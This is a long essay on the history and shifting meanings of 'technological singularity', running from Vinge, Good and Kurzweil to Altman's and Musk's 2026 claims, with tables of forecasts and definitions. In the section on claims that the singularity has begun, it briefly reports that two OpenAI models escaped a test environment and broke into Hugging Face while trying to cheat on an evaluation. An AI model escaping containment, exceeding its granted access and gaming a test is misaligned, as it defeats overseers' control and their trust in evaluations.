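| Computers that read documents and model what they have read | 2001 | 2010s | Roughly right, if a little early |
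| A drug that blocks the fat insulin receptor gene, so that people can eat freely | 2005 | 2010 to 2015 | Missed: today's popular weight-loss drugs mainly reduce appetite |
| The ability to overcome most major diseases and greatly slow ageing | 2005 | 2010s | Missed |
| Effective models of every region of the brain | 2005 | Mid-2020s | Missed |
| Tabletop machines that make almost any product from cheap materials | 2005 | 2020s | No sign of them |
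| A computer that passes a demanding Turing test | 1999 | 2029 | Open |

In 2024 Kurzweil wrote that "we have kept on schedule for the Singularity", but his own figures are less encouraging. He reported that a dollar bought about 11,200 times as much computing power as in 2005, after inflation, which is roughly 13.5 doublings in 18 years, or one every sixteen months. Doubling every year would have produced an increase of about 262,000 times. A $699 graphics card from 2020 performed about 30 trillion standard calculations per second. His forecast for $1,000 of computing was a few hundred times higher, although the gap is smaller for the low-precision arithmetic that AI systems often use.

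An 11,000-fold improvement is still enormous, and the pace has quickened, since doubling took about twenty months on average between 1959 and 2005, according to figures in the same book. But the date of 2045 depends on much faster growth. Even if the forecasts for the early 2030s came true, with doubling every sixteen months $1,000 would not buy 10²⁶ calculations per second until sometime between the late 2050s and the early 2070s.

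The 2029 forecast has done better. Many observers thought it absurd in 1999, and Kurzweil cites a 2018 survey in which AI experts expected human-level machines around 2060. By 2024 he was joking that he was one of the cautious ones compared with forecasters on the prediction website Metaculus. In July 2026, the Metaculus forecasts for artificial general intelligence were August 2028 for a "weakly general" AI and October 2032 for a stricter version, so 2029 is now an ordinary forecast. Kurzweil also has a bet on the date with the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor, using a version of the Turing test that Kurzweil considers much harder than others.

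Kurzweil was less successful in predicting how machines would get there. Large language models learned mainly from huge collections of text, and engineers built them without working models of every brain region. In 2001 he had mentioned such a route, in which computers would read the world's literature for themselves, but he thought copying the brain's design was the most compelling one.

The technology for the merger is further behind. In 2005 Kurzweil expected nanotechnology to mature in the 2020s, but in 2024 he expected this in the 2030s. Surgeons have implanted electrodes in the brains of more than 100,000 people, mostly to treat Parkinson's disease, but only a small number of patients have implants that let them control a computer. Nobody has sent nanobots through the capillaries of a human brain or connected a neocortex to additional layers in the cloud. If AI arrives on his timetable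 but the nanobots do not, machines will surpass people well before people can merge with them, an outcome closer to the singularity Vinge described.

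## Attempts to separate or retire the meanings, 2006 to 2023

As Kurzweil's books brought the singularity to a wide public, some people who had used the word for longer tried to narrow its meaning again. One was Michael Anissimov, a colleague of Yudkowsky's at the Singularity Institute. In a blog post, "Why Confuse or Dilute a Perfectly Good Concept", he complained that writers were adding to a definition that had originally been about a greater-than-human intelligence speeding up progress. He wrote that it did not include life extension, biotechnology or nanotechnology in general, progress driven by humans, or "flying cars and other generalized future hype". Danaylov (2012), in *17 Definitions of the Technological Singularity*, quoted the post that April without giving its date, so Anissimov had written it by then.

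Anissimov described Vinge's concept fairly well, but slightly too narrowly. The four routes Vinge listed in 1993 included biological improvement of the human intellect, and by 1998 he treated faster progress as a plausible side effect of a greater mind, not as part of the definition.

*Singularity Defined and Refined*, a reply on the website that carries Danaylov's list, objects to Anissimov's advice to stick to the "original documents". It compares following that advice to guarding scripture, and questions whether a colossal intelligence would be intelligent if it failed to create a utopia. But building a good outcome into the definition would make it impossible to state Vinge's warning that superhuman minds might end the human era, because a mind that harmed people would not count as intelligent.

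### Yudkowsky's three schools

In an essay for the institute's blog, Yudkowsky (2007) sorted discussions of the singularity into three schools. He gave each a fairly modest core claim and a strong claim.

| School | Advocates he named | Core claim | Strong claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change | Kurzweil, John Smart and (with a question mark) Alvin Toffler | Technology feeds on itself, so people who judge by the recent past expect too little change | Technology follows smooth curves, so forecasters can date new inventions, including AI, fairly precisely |
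| Event horizon | Vinge | Human brains have produced all progress so far. Technology will soon improve on them, and the future will then be different in kind | Only an equally intelligent mind could know what a superhuman one would do, so the future after that point is absolutely unpredictable |
| Intelligence explosion | Good, Yudkowsky | Minds smarter than any human's could use their intelligence to make themselves smarter still | Each improvement triggers more than one further improvement of similar size on average, and intelligence surges until it meets physical limits |

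The core claims support one another. Technology could speed up, produce a greater mind, and then speed up further through that mind's inventions. The strong claims, however, conflict. Yudkowsky's example is a forecast for 2099 that extends Moore's law past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI. Such a forecast requires outguessing a greater mind, which is impossible under the strong event-horizon claim. It also contradicts the strong explosion claim, because minds running at the speed of transistors would not keep to the pace set by human engineers.

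An example shows how far apart the claims are. If such an AI arrives in 2029 and computers keep doubling in speed every two years, there would be 35 doublings by 2099, making computers about 34 billion times faster. In Yudkowsky's 1996 series, machines do the research and each doubling takes half as long as the last, so the same 35 doublings would be over by 2033, if physical limits allowed them. Someone who held the strong event-horizon claim would reject both dates.

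Yudkowsky did not spell out the conflict between the event horizon and explosion schools. The explosion school predicts that intelligence will surge until it meets physical limits, while the event horizon school calls that same period absolutely unpredictable. His chess example suggests a way to reconcile them. He wrote that to know where the chess computer Deep Blue would move, you must play at its level. But a weak player can still predict that Deep Blue will win. If only a greater mind's particular choices are unpredictable, both schools could be right, although the event horizon claim would then be much weaker. Vinge had stopped defending the strong version of that claim by 1998. Danaylov thinks that Vinge belongs equally to the explosion school, which is reasonable given the runaway described in Vinge's 1993 paper.

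All three of Yudkowsky's schools allow for changes to humans as well as machines, but none is about merging as such. Yudkowsky named brain-computer interfaces alongside AI as ways to improve on human intelligence. In his illustration of the feedback loop, people with such interfaces use their better minds to design the next generation. Sandberg's 1998 classification had a category for people becoming more than human, but Yudkowsky's has no equivalent. Two years before Yudkowsky's classification, Kurzweil had called the singularity the culmination of a merger, yet Yudkowsky put him in the accelerating-change school, whose claims concern only the curves of technological change.

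He did not count the Extropians' "time of fastest technological development" as a school of thought, because a school needed premises and conclusions and nothing followed from this definition. A fourth meaning annoyed him more. He described it as some crazy nerds expecting some unspecified huge event, and said people invented it after reading a blog post about a newspaper article.

### Growth models and Chalmers's argument

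Sandberg, who by then worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, included more kinds of singularity than Yudkowsky did. Sandberg (2009), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, reviewed everything from conceptual sketches to detailed models of economic growth and attempts to fit equations to historical data. He concluded that even small increasing returns generally tend to produce radical growth. (Returns are increasing when doubling the inputs more than doubles the output.)

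Suppose a quantity starts at 1 and grows according to dx/dt = 0.03xᵖ, which means it grows by 3 percent a year at first. With p = 2, the square law behind von Foerster's forecast, it reaches infinity after 33 years. If p is only 1.1, it still reaches infinity, but after 333 years. For the first century, the second case would look much like ordinary growth, with the quantity rising to about 35, compared with 20 under exponential growth. A model can therefore contain a true singularity too distant to matter in practice, and a small error in p can move its date by centuries.

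The equation also doesn't specify whether humans, machines or people with implants produce the increasing returns; any of them could. *Models of a Singularity (extended abstract)* (Sandberg, 2011) describes the technological singularity as a "set of concepts", which fits this range of possibilities.

Chalmers chose one concept from the set, the intelligence explosion, and in his 2010 paper he rebuilt Good's argument for it in steps. He used "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average human and "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human. "AI++" is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. The argument has three premises:

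1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.

It follows that there will be AI++ before too long. Each step includes the condition "absent defeaters", where a defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their ability to design others, such as a war or a decision not to proceed. "Before long" can mean centuries and "soon after" can mean decades, so someone could accept the whole argument and reject every date that Vinge and Kurzweil gave.

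The second premise depends on how people make the first AI. According to The New Atlantis, Chalmers explained in a talk that the method has to be *extendible*, meaning that improving it yields something more intelligent, and that neither biological reproduction nor brain emulation qualifies. Parents produce human-level intelligence, but having more children does not produce smarter ones. Copying a brain into a computer at first only reproduces the same mind. Machine learning looks more promising, because engineers can improve the algorithm and train it for longer. But Walsh (2016) replies in *The Singularity May Never Be Near* that a system may learn a task very well without being able to improve the way it learns, just as people find it easier to get better at one skill than at learning in general.

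Replying to the 26 contributions to a symposium on the paper, Chalmers defined a singularity as a rapid rise to superintelligence in which each generation of "intelligent systems" creates more intelligent ones. This wording would include enhanced people who designed better enhancements, but the three premises would not, because they begin with a machine.

### Machine or posthuman

Amnon Eden, of the Sapience Project, a London think tank, made the most thorough attempt to sort out the academic debate. Eden (2016), in *The Singularity Controversy*, recalls that by 2009 he and his colleagues could not assess the singularity's critics because it was unclear which arguments they were attacking. Accounts disagreed about the singularity's cause and timescale, whether it was an event or a period, and whether the superior intelligence would be a machine or posthuman (descended from people whom technology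 had changed profoundly). Eden organised conference sessions in Barcelona and Munich, then invited essays from both sides. By early 2012 he and three other editors had collected these into *Singularity Hypotheses*, published in 2013 with a critic's short rebuttal after each essay.

Eden concluded that all careful accounts of the singularity share three elements (superintelligence, acceleration and discontinuity) but describe two very different scenarios. In one, people build superintelligent machines. In the other, for which he cites Kurzweil, people become superintelligent themselves by merging their biology with technology. The editors arranged the book accordingly, with two parts on machine intelligence and its risks, one on human enhancement and one for the critics.

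The shared elements vary from writer to writer. Good describes an acceleration in intelligence, Kurzweil in computing power per dollar and Hanson in economic output, and any one of these could speed up without the others. The formula still helps to separate some positions. The physicist Eric Chaisson accepts acceleration and superintelligence but denies that the next step will be any more important than earlier leaps in cosmic evolution, so he rejects only the discontinuity.

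Both scenarios in Eden's formula require superintelligence, so merging people with machines counts as a singularity only if it produces a far greater mind. The merger is therefore a route to the singularity, as human-computer interfaces were for Vinge.

Eden adds that the machine scenario is often dystopian, while the posthuman one is usually utopian and promises an end to disease, ageing and hunger. He thinks that this ambiguity caused endless confusion and helped to undermine the legitimacy of the debate. It is easy to see how. A warning about the singularity sounds absurd to someone who has learned that the word means the end of disease, and a promise of the singularity sounds sinister to someone who has just watched *The Terminator*. (Eden also blames Hollywood, whose malevolent robots hardly any serious account includes.)

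But either scenario could turn out badly. Vinge worried in 1993 about what amplified humans might do with their evolved aggression. Eden writes that a superintelligence could be lethally indifferent to ordinary people whether it was artificial, posthuman or alien, and he compares this to humans' treatment of pigs. We could therefore answer his essayists' question about which kind will come first, "Will our successors be our descendants?", without knowing whether things will go well.

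### Infinity and the name

Marcus Hutter, a computer scientist at the Australian National University, kept the word and took its mathematical sense literally. *Can Intelligence Explode?* (Hutter, 2012) describes the technological singularity as a scenario in which self-accelerating technology causes infinite progress in finite time. It also distinguishes several ideas that others had conflated. An intelligence *explosion* is a rapid rise in intelligence to far beyond the human level, while an intelligence *singularity* would be infinite intelligence in finite time. A speed explosion is a rapid increase in computing power, which need not make anyone more intelligent.

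To show the last point, Hutter imagines a simulated society that runs on ever faster computers. If the inhabitants and their surroundings speed up together, they notice only that the outside world seems to slow down. Outsiders see events become too fast to follow and may eventually be unable to tell the society from noise, so neither group experiences an intelligence explosion.

Infinity can also come from the choice of scale. In another of Hutter's examples, perfect chess has intelligence I = 1, and a program improves steadily, without an explosion, until it gets there. Measured by 1/(1 − I), the same program scores 10 when I = 0.9, 1,000 when I = 0.999, and infinity when I = 1. Hutter doubts that this would be a real explosion. The infinite score resembles the false singularity at the edge of a black hole.

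Hutter thinks the laws of physics will probably prevent a singularity in the strict sense. He would accept a reasonable approximation, such as turning the whole planet into the most efficient computer possible. If engineering problems stopped the process much earlier, he would call the result a phase transition or something less spectacular.

Hutter's view of merging is the most sceptical in this group. He argues that a human brain has a bounded capacity and cannot explode, even with a direct link to a computer. A brain with technology attached to it might, but "what would explode is the increasingly dominant artificial part", and the biological brain would eventually become superfluous. He concludes that amplification through interfaces can work only until it breaks down or the person has in effect become software. By Kurzweil's own figures, too, the machine part of a mind would end up millions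 of times larger than the biological part, and the two men disagree mainly about whether to call the result human. However, Hutter's argument is about growth without limit, and a person could become far more intelligent than anyone alive today while the biological part still did useful work.

Walsh, a computer scientist at the University of New South Wales, kept the word "singularity", although he pointed out that many proponents argue only for exponential growth, which is not a mathematical singularity. He added that whether growth in intelligence counts as exponential depends on the scale used to measure it. He used the word for the time when a machine able to redesign itself begins to improve exponentially and quickly surpasses humans.

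Walsh argued that runaway self-improvement might never happen, but he also predicted superhuman AI within 30 or 40 years, which would be the singularity by Vinge's definition. Someone who read only his title could easily think he doubted superhuman AI as well. He also regretted that the singularity had become associated with life extension and transhumanism, because this distracted people from the question of whether machines could improve themselves like this. Anissimov, who was on the other side of the argument, had made much the same complaint.

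### Calls to retire the word

The novelist Ramez Naam wrote fiction about neural implants and uploaded brains and taught at Singularity University, so people assumed that he believed in a singularity. In a blog post quoted in *Are we headed for a Singularity?* (2014), he wrote that the word's definition had shifted over the previous few years, "weakening its meaning". People's assumption about him suggests that the word had shifted partly toward implants and uploads, which had become enough to bring it to mind.

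Naam then debated the subject with the futurist George Dvorsky in *Is It Time to Give Up on the Singularity?* Naam accepts that smarter-than-human machines are possible but says that nothing about them would be infinite. He says that a singularity in mathematics is a division by zero, and that a mind twice as smart as a human could not suddenly make itself infinitely smart. He objects to using the word for anything less because people mean different things by it and because its quasi-religious aura encourages "sloppy and even magical reasoning". People worried about their health, poverty or the climate, he says, are told that the singularity will take care of the problem.

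Dvorsky replies that nobody is claiming infinity, only that machine intelligence could go quickly from very little to a very high level. He had understood the word as a comparison with an event horizon, a blind spot in people's predictions, and thinks it still works in that limited sense. But he agrees that it has picked up too many other meanings, and says that it "describes what we don't know rather than what we do know". He would replace it with terms such as "Machine Intelligence Explosion" or "Superintelligent Digital Ecologies".

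Naam's first objection applies to the name more than to the forecast, and Vinge had already conceded it in 1998. The objection that the word causes confusion is stronger, and the debate supports it. Naam took the word to imply infinity and Dvorsky took it to mean a limit on foresight, so they spent several exchanges on the definition before discussing the risks.

Others also criticized the word. *Against The Singularity*, an undated essay, notes that mice multiply exponentially when they find a pile of grain and that nobody considers this a singularity. It adds that "intelligence explosion" is already a perfectly good name. *We need a better word than "Singularity"* accepts that people need a term for a change too profound for those living before it to understand, but objects that scientists were already using this one. It also says that 1/x increases "exponentially" near zero, which is the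 confusion that Walsh corrects.

Ted Chu (2014) was glad that a term as catchy as "singularity" was spreading the idea of a posthuman future. But unlike critics who wanted the word to be more about machines, he feared that most people took it to mean a future in which technology overwhelms humans and leaves no place for them. His complaint shows that the merger meaning had not displaced the older one by 2014.

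### The institute's new name and Bostrom's book

In January 2013 the Singularity Institute became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), mainly for commercial reasons. MIRI (2013) explained that Singularity University had bought the institute's annual conference, the Singularity Summit, in December 2012, and that the institute had agreed as part of the deal to change its name to avoid brand confusion.

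The institute had other reasons for choosing the new name. In its market research, researchers said they could feel awkward working for an organisation whose name sounded narrow or "partisan", and they recommended something very general. The institute was also moving towards technical research, having passed its work on rationality to another organisation. A month later, MIRI described this as a shift away from "movement-building". The announcement contains no argument about the meaning of "singularity", so it is weak evidence that the institute had rejected the concept. The institute's mission was still to ensure that the creation of smarter-than-human intelligence, the event Vinge had called the singularity, benefits society.

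In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom chose not to use the word "singularity" because of its meanings, which settled the question about the word he had raised at Hanson's symposium. He wrote that people had used it "confusedly in many disparate senses", that it had acquired techno-utopian and almost millenarian associations, and that most of these meanings and associations were irrelevant to his argument. He was interested in the related idea of an intelligence explosion, particularly the prospect of machine superintelligence.

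Bostrom also separated that idea from curves of accelerating growth. Hanson had estimated that the world economy doubled every 224,000 years among hunter-gatherers, every 909 years under farming and every 6.3 years in industrial society. Farming thus made growth about 246 times faster, and industry made it about 144 times faster again. Another change of similar size would cut the doubling time to between nine and sixteen days, and Bostrom gives a figure of about two weeks. He agrees that such fast growth is hard to imagine without minds much faster and more efficient than biological ones, but he says the case for taking machine intelligence seriously does not need these extrapolations. Distrust of Kurzweil's charts is therefore not a reason to dismiss the book.

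Although Bostrom had changed his vocabulary, Walsh cited the same book two years later as evidence that Bostrom had "predicted a technological singularity".

### Wood's definition and the terms in use now

The futurist David Wood wanted to keep the word and define it better. In a chapter published by Transpolitica, he distinguishes four rival usages: the disruption of particular industries, Kurzweil's transformation of all human life, the takeover by machines that Turing foresaw in 1951, and Vinge's unforeseeable future. Wood defines the singularity as an unprecedented discontinuity in human history, triggered by AIs comprehensively more intelligent than humans, that takes at most a decade once it starts and has outcomes that are practically impossible to foresee.

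Wood sees no contradiction in calling for urgent action on something unforeseeable. If a terrorist connected a nuclear bomb to an unpredictable radioactive decay, he writes, nobody could say when it would explode, but everyone would know that the result would be devastating. The comparison works for timing but is less helpful for outcomes, because people know what nuclear bombs do, and Wood's fourth condition is that they do not know what a superintelligence would do.

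He also says his definition fits well with Vinge's writings, although it excludes two of the cases Vinge allowed. The table applies four definitions to three imaginary futures.

| Future | Vinge | Eden | Wood | Hutter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine intelligence grows exponentially past the human level and transforms society unforeseeably within ten years | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Someone builds a superhuman machine, but it improves slowly and society adjusts over fifty years | Yes | No | No | No |
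| People with brain-computer interfaces become superhuman first, improve the interfaces ever faster and transform society within ten years | Yes | Yes | No | No |

Hutter's column contains no singularities because nothing in these futures becomes infinite, though he might accept the first or third as an approximation if it went far enough. For the merger, the choice of definition matters most in the third future, which Vinge and Eden would count as a singularity but Wood would not, because no AI triggers it.

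Wood (2023) was still listing confusions about the singularity in a magazine article. He opens by equating the singularity with the creation of artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine with human-level general abilities. Strictly speaking, this is a fifth usage, because AGI could arrive without the sudden change that his four-part definition requires.

Technical writers had meanwhile adopted separate terms for most of what "singularity" used to cover. The LessWrong Wiki, a reference work for a community that grew up around Yudkowsky's writing, describes the word as having several meanings and points readers to some of the narrower ones.

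| What people wanted to say | Narrower term |
|---|---|
| A machine with general abilities at the human level | Human-level AI, or AGI |
| A mind far beyond the human level | Superintelligence |
| Intelligent systems designing better ones in a runaway loop | Intelligence explosion |
| Much faster computing, with or without better thinking | Speed explosion |
| A sudden or gradual transition | Hard or soft takeoff |
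| The limit on predicting what a greater mind will do | Event horizon thesis |
| Raising human intellect with technology | Intelligence amplification |

"Superintelligence" only partly replaced "singularity". Philosophers who argue about Good's loop often still call it the singularity, as Thorstad did in the title of his 2024 paper. "Superintelligence" can also be as broad as Vinge's concept. Bostrom's 1997 definition, which Danaylov quotes, leaves open whether a superintelligence runs on a computer, a network or cultured brain tissue. The term is limited to AI only when the word "machine" precedes it.

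The new terms work better for writing about machines than for writing about merging with them. "Intelligence amplification" covers everything from a good workstation to a rebuilt brain, and no term in the table names a moment when humanity and its technology become one. Kurzweil had no ready substitute for "singularity", and as Bostrom and others stopped using the word, his use of it made up a larger share of the total.

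## The word in institutions, dictionaries and the news, 2008 to 2026

Most people who know the word "singularity" probably learned it from an organisation's name, a magazine or a news report. In *The Singularity Cult*, Horgan (2025) recalls being the "token skeptic" at the 2008 Singularity Summit in San Jose, where he debated Kurzweil in front of hundreds of people. He describes the event the audience was waiting for as an "explosion of human-machine intelligence". Good's explosion involved only machines, so Horgan's phrase combines Good's idea with Kurzweil's merger.

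Kurzweil and the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis founded Singularity University in the same year. It offers courses on fast-improving technologies, mostly to executives and entrepreneurs, and Wood says it uses the word in a sense closer to business disruption. In that sense, a camera maker that loses its market to smartphones has been through something like a singularity, even though nobody has created a greater mind or merged with a machine. Ramez Naam taught there while arguing that people should give up the word, which suggests that the name didn't stand for a doctrine.

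In 2012, the Singularity Institute, which worked on superhuman machines, sold the Singularity Summit to Singularity University, which taught business people. The institute gave up the name "Singularity", which the university kept.

### Two magazines in 2011

In February 2011, *Time* put the singularity on its cover with the headline "2045: The Year Man Becomes Immortal". The cover emphasised immortality, which Anissimov wanted to keep out of the definition. According to The Week's *TIME's report on our robotic future*, AI would be so dominant and abundant by 2045 that people would merge with machines as "super-intelligent cyborgs" or scan their minds into computers and live as software. A third possibility was that the robots would turn on us. In this account, AI comes first and merging is one of several things that might follow.

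Two months later, *The New Yorker* wrote about Watson, the IBM computer that had won the television quiz *Jeopardy!*. In a passage quoted by the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction, the magazine described what Kurzweil calls the singularity as the moment when AI becomes as strong as humankind, if not stronger. The description left out merging, which Kurzweil had made part of his account in 2005.

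### Altman's "merge"

In his 2017 essay *The Merge*, Sam Altman, who runs the AI company OpenAI, proposed "the merge" as a replacement for "the singularity". He wrote that people in Silicon Valley liked to guess the year when humans and machines would merge, and that most guesses fell between 2025 and 2075. "People used to call this the singularity," he added. He thought the older word made many people uncomfortable now that the event felt real, and that it wrongly suggested a single moment.

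Altman's opening sentence also allows for a future in which rapidly improving AI or a genetically enhanced species surpasses humans without a merger, so "this" could refer to either meaning. Hudson (2017) noticed the problem immediately and replied that the traditional singularity was less a statement about humanity than a theory that machines would improve too fast for anyone to predict the future. He also pointed out that Altman's version assumes the machines will want to bring people with them.

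Altman thought the merge had started a few years earlier. He wrote that people take instructions from their phones, and that social media feeds determine how they feel and search engines determine what they think. People in turn improve the algorithms, so in his view the two evolve together. He thought the merge could take very different forms, from electrodes in the brain to becoming "really close friends with a chatbot".

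These examples show strong influence, but a phone and its owner are still separate. If influence counted as merging, people began merging with clocks and newspapers long ago. Electrodes are a much stricter test, and an essay that accepts both leaves it unclear what would count as not merging. Kurzweil's forecast is easier to check because he specifies a connection between the brain and additional computing power.

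Altman wanted a merge because he argued that two species will fight if both want to be dominant, so everyone would be better off on one team. He guessed that people would otherwise serve as the "biological bootloader for digital intelligence" (a bootloader is the small program that starts a computer's main system) and then fade away. In The Nation (2026), a critic contrasts this essay with Altman's statement of May 2026 that OpenAI wants to build tools that augment people, "not entities to replace them". Altman could reply that a merge is meant to prevent replacement, but he had also written that humans would design their own descendants.

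### The Popular Mechanics article

Kurzweil's 2024 book gave reporters a simpler definition. A New York Times profile from that year, *Ray Kurzweil Still Says He Will Merge With A.I.*, describes the singularity as a "long hypothesized moment when people will merge with artificial intelligence". People had long hypothesised about a singularity, but mostly about a different event. The presenter of the radio programme Science Friday introduced the term as the idea that "in the next stage of evolution, humans and machines will merge", and credited Kurzweil's 2005 book with making it popular.

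An article by Darren Orf for the magazine Popular Mechanics spread the wording further. Its summary, which a continuing education blog reposted in July 2025, describes the singularity as the time "when human and intelligence will merge" and as a concept borrowed from quantum physics (Orf, 2025, *A Scientist Says Humans Will Reach the Singularity Within 20 Years*). The word "artificial" is presumably missing before "intelligence". The article's opening, which another blog reposted that December, has "when man and machine merge" (Popular Mechanics, 2025, *Scientist Says Humans Will Reach the Singularity Within 20 Years*).

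By November 2026 the article had reached Croatian readers under a headline with a 19-year countdown for humanity. Both this headline and the earlier one point to 2045, the date Kurzweil published in 2005, so the difference between them doesn't mean he had brought his forecast forward.

The Hungarian article on Origo, also from 2026, both defines the singularity as the union of human and artificial intelligence and traces the term to quantum physics. Two writers could have chosen the same definition independently, since it follows Kurzweil's book, but they are less likely to have made the same mistake about physics. So Origo's version probably comes from Orf's article, directly or through another outlet.

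Stories like these can keep a definition in circulation for years without anyone new adopting it. The English, Croatian and Hungarian versions are weak evidence that three groups of writers separately came to think of the singularity as a merger, though they are better evidence of what readers in those languages may now believe.

### Claims that the singularity has begun

In June 2025 Altman returned to the older word, "singularity." *The Gentle Singularity* opens with "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." Altman wrote that humanity was close to building digital superintelligence and that life so far seemed much less weird than one might expect. He wrote that in the 2030s people would still love their families and swim in lakes, while science would move far faster than before.

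Most of the essay concerns machines. Altman thought advanced AI might matter most for speeding up AI research. The AI of 2025 could not rewrite its own code without people, but it helped them build better systems, which he called a "larval version of recursive self-improvement". He expected further loops in which robots build robots and data centres help build data centres.

Merging has a smaller part. Altman gave high-bandwidth brain-computer interfaces as an example of what people might discover by 2035. He thought some people would probably decide to "plug in", while many would live much as before. "The singularity happens bit by bit, and the merge happens slowly," he added. In 2017 he had treated "the merge" as the new name for the singularity, but here he described them as separate processes.

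Altman also described progress as one smooth exponential curve that "always looks vertical looking forward and flat going backwards". Any exponential looks this way from every point on it. Something that doubles every year will be 1,024 times larger in ten years and was less than a thousandth of its present size ten years ago, whether the starting point is 1990, today or 2040. The shape of the curve is therefore not evidence that people have just passed an event horizon. Altman's better evidence is the research loop. If AI let researchers do a decade's work in a year, as he suggests it might, a quantity that used to double every year would double about every five weeks.

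Elon Musk, who runs the carmaker Tesla and the AI company xAI, declared in January 2026 that "we have entered the Singularity" and that 2026 was its year. Electrek (2026) quotes the claim and points out that he had earlier predicted human-level AI by 2025. LaPresse (2026) reports that, on a podcast with Diamandis, Musk described the singularity as an irreversible moment when AI accelerates exponentially and surpasses human intelligence, "a point of no return, similar to an event horizon". This definition does not require anyone to have a brain implant, although Musk also owns Neuralink, a company that makes them.

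Musk and Altman borrow different features of a black hole. Altman describes a horizon that people cross without noticing much, as Moravec and Bostrom had suggested, while Musk describes one that nobody can return from. Neither is mainly making Vinge's point that nobody outside can see in.

At the end of January, Musk was more cautious about how far the process had gone. Reacting to Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, he wrote that it was "just the very early stages of the singularity" and that people used much less than a billionth of the Sun's power, according to Fortune (2026). Humanity uses about 20 trillion watts, or roughly one part in 19 trillion of the Sun's output. If energy use grew by 3 percent a year, it would take more than three centuries to reach a billionth, so by that measure the "early stages" could last a very long time.

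Altman made his best-known remark about the singularity on 25 July 2026, in a podcast interview with Ti Morse about starting a company (Morse (2026), *Sam Altman*). *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026)) quotes him as saying, "We are now, like, in the singularity," and "This is the moment." Days earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that two of its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into the AI platform Hugging Face while trying to cheat on an evaluation.

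He did not define "singularity" in the quoted remarks. Judging by the previous year's essay, he probably meant that the gradual rise towards superintelligence was under way, and he had counted AI's help with AI research as part of that rise. Nothing in the remarks suggests that people had merged with machines. In a later interview, reported by CTech, he admitted that he had expected software businesses to face disruption soon after GPT-4 appeared in 2023, and said that "the economy just has so much inertia".

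Musk made his strongest claim after Levent Alpöge, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, announced that he and the company's AI, Claude, had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI* reports that on 22 November Musk wrote that undeniable superintelligence had arrived, and welcomed people to the singularity. The AI researcher Yann LeCun replied that cars still cannot drive themselves in all conditions, while most 17-year-olds learn to drive in about twenty hours.

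### What reporters and critics took the claim to be

Journalists had to supply their own definitions. Zahn (2026), in *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived*, describes the singularity as a threshold at which the technology can improve itself, with rapid progress that may be hard to control. Al Jazeera's *Sam Altman says AI has entered ‘singularity’* defines it as the point at which AI outpaces human intelligence and becomes difficult to control. Quiroz-Gutierrez first writes that Kurzweil predicted that humans and computers would essentially merge around 2045, but later in the same article describes Kurzweil's singularity as a break in which machines overtake humanity and progress becomes impossible to predict. The second version is closer to Vinge than to Kurzweil, who thinks the overall trends are predictable.

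In *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of the AI industry, complained that, as far as he knew, none of the executives had defined the term. Musk's podcast comments did come fairly close to a definition. Marcus then went through the possible definitions. He argued that people could still shut the systems down, had not merged with AI through brain-computer interfaces, and could still foresee something of the future. To test Good's standard, that a machine must surpass people at every intellectual activity, he used a list of ten tasks from an earlier bet and judged that current AI could do no more than two. This was his own count in the summer of 2026, and a more generous marker might have given a higher one. But his method is sound, because he tested each meaning against different evidence.

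Brian Jackson, a business analyst whom Quiroz-Gutierrez interviewed, said that escaping a test environment would be part of the singularity, but that an AI would also have to set its own goals and sustain itself. Vinge's definition requires neither of these, so a superhuman machine that obeyed every instruction would still satisfy it.

Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter of the University of Sydney gave a more academic rebuttal in *Sam Altman says we’re ‘in the singularity’ with AI* (2026). They write that the term "has a precise meaning", which they take from Vinge's 1993 paper. In their version, machine intelligence exceeds human intelligence and begins improving itself, and the resulting acceleration is too fast for people to predict or control. This is Vinge's main scenario, but their definition is narrower than his, because his paper also allowed for people who become superhuman with the help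 of computers or biology.

Reference works show a similar mixture. The Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction defines the singularity as the point when technological innovation radically transforms society, especially when artificial general intelligence outpaces human intelligence. It then adds "the transition to posthumanity", which could include humans merging with technology but does not require it.

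Sheposh (2024), in the EBSCO encyclopedia entry *Technological singularity*, begins with technology overwhelming civilisation and expects humans either to merge with technology or to be replaced by it. The entry traces the word to astrophysics, which is closer to its origin than quantum physics. But it dates von Neumann's use of the term to 1958, the year after he died, because Ulam published his recollection of it that year. It also attributes to Kurzweil a 2005 definition of the singularity as the moment machine intelligence exceeds human intelligence, which is not the definition he gave in *The Singularity Is Near*.

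The table below compares ten definitions chosen to cover several kinds of publication. The proportion of definitions with each meaning does not show how common that meaning is overall.

| Source and date | Trigger | Who or what changes | Is the future called unforeseeable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Week on *Time*'s 2011 cover story | AI becomes dominant and abundant | People, who merge with machines or become software | No |
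| *The New Yorker*, 2011 | AI becomes as strong as humankind or stronger | Machines | No |
| Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction, 2023 | Technological innovation, especially AI that outpaces people | Society, and people if they become posthuman | No |
| Sheposh, 2024 | Accelerating growth of technology | People, who merge with technology or are replaced | Partly: technology may surpass human understanding |
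| The New York Times, 2024 | People merge with AI | People | No |
| Orf, 2025 | Human and artificial intelligence merge | People | No |
| Zahn, July 2026 | AI can improve itself | Machines | No, but progress may be hard to control |
| Al Jazeera, July 2026 | AI outpaces human intelligence | Machines | No, but AI becomes hard to control |
| Riemer and Peter, July 2026 | Machines exceed human intelligence and improve themselves | Machines | Yes |
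| El Cronista, November 2026 | AI far surpasses human capabilities | Machines and the pace of technology | No |

In this small group, the subject of a report seems to matter more than its date. The two definitions that consist only of a merger come from articles about Kurzweil, while those from 2026 come from articles about claims by AI executives, and all of these are about machines. The Croatian and Hungarian articles show that the merger meaning did not disappear in 2026, and Shivam's explainer, published the same month as Altman's remark, included both. (The New Yorker's definition is an exception, since the magazine was describing Kurzweil's view.)

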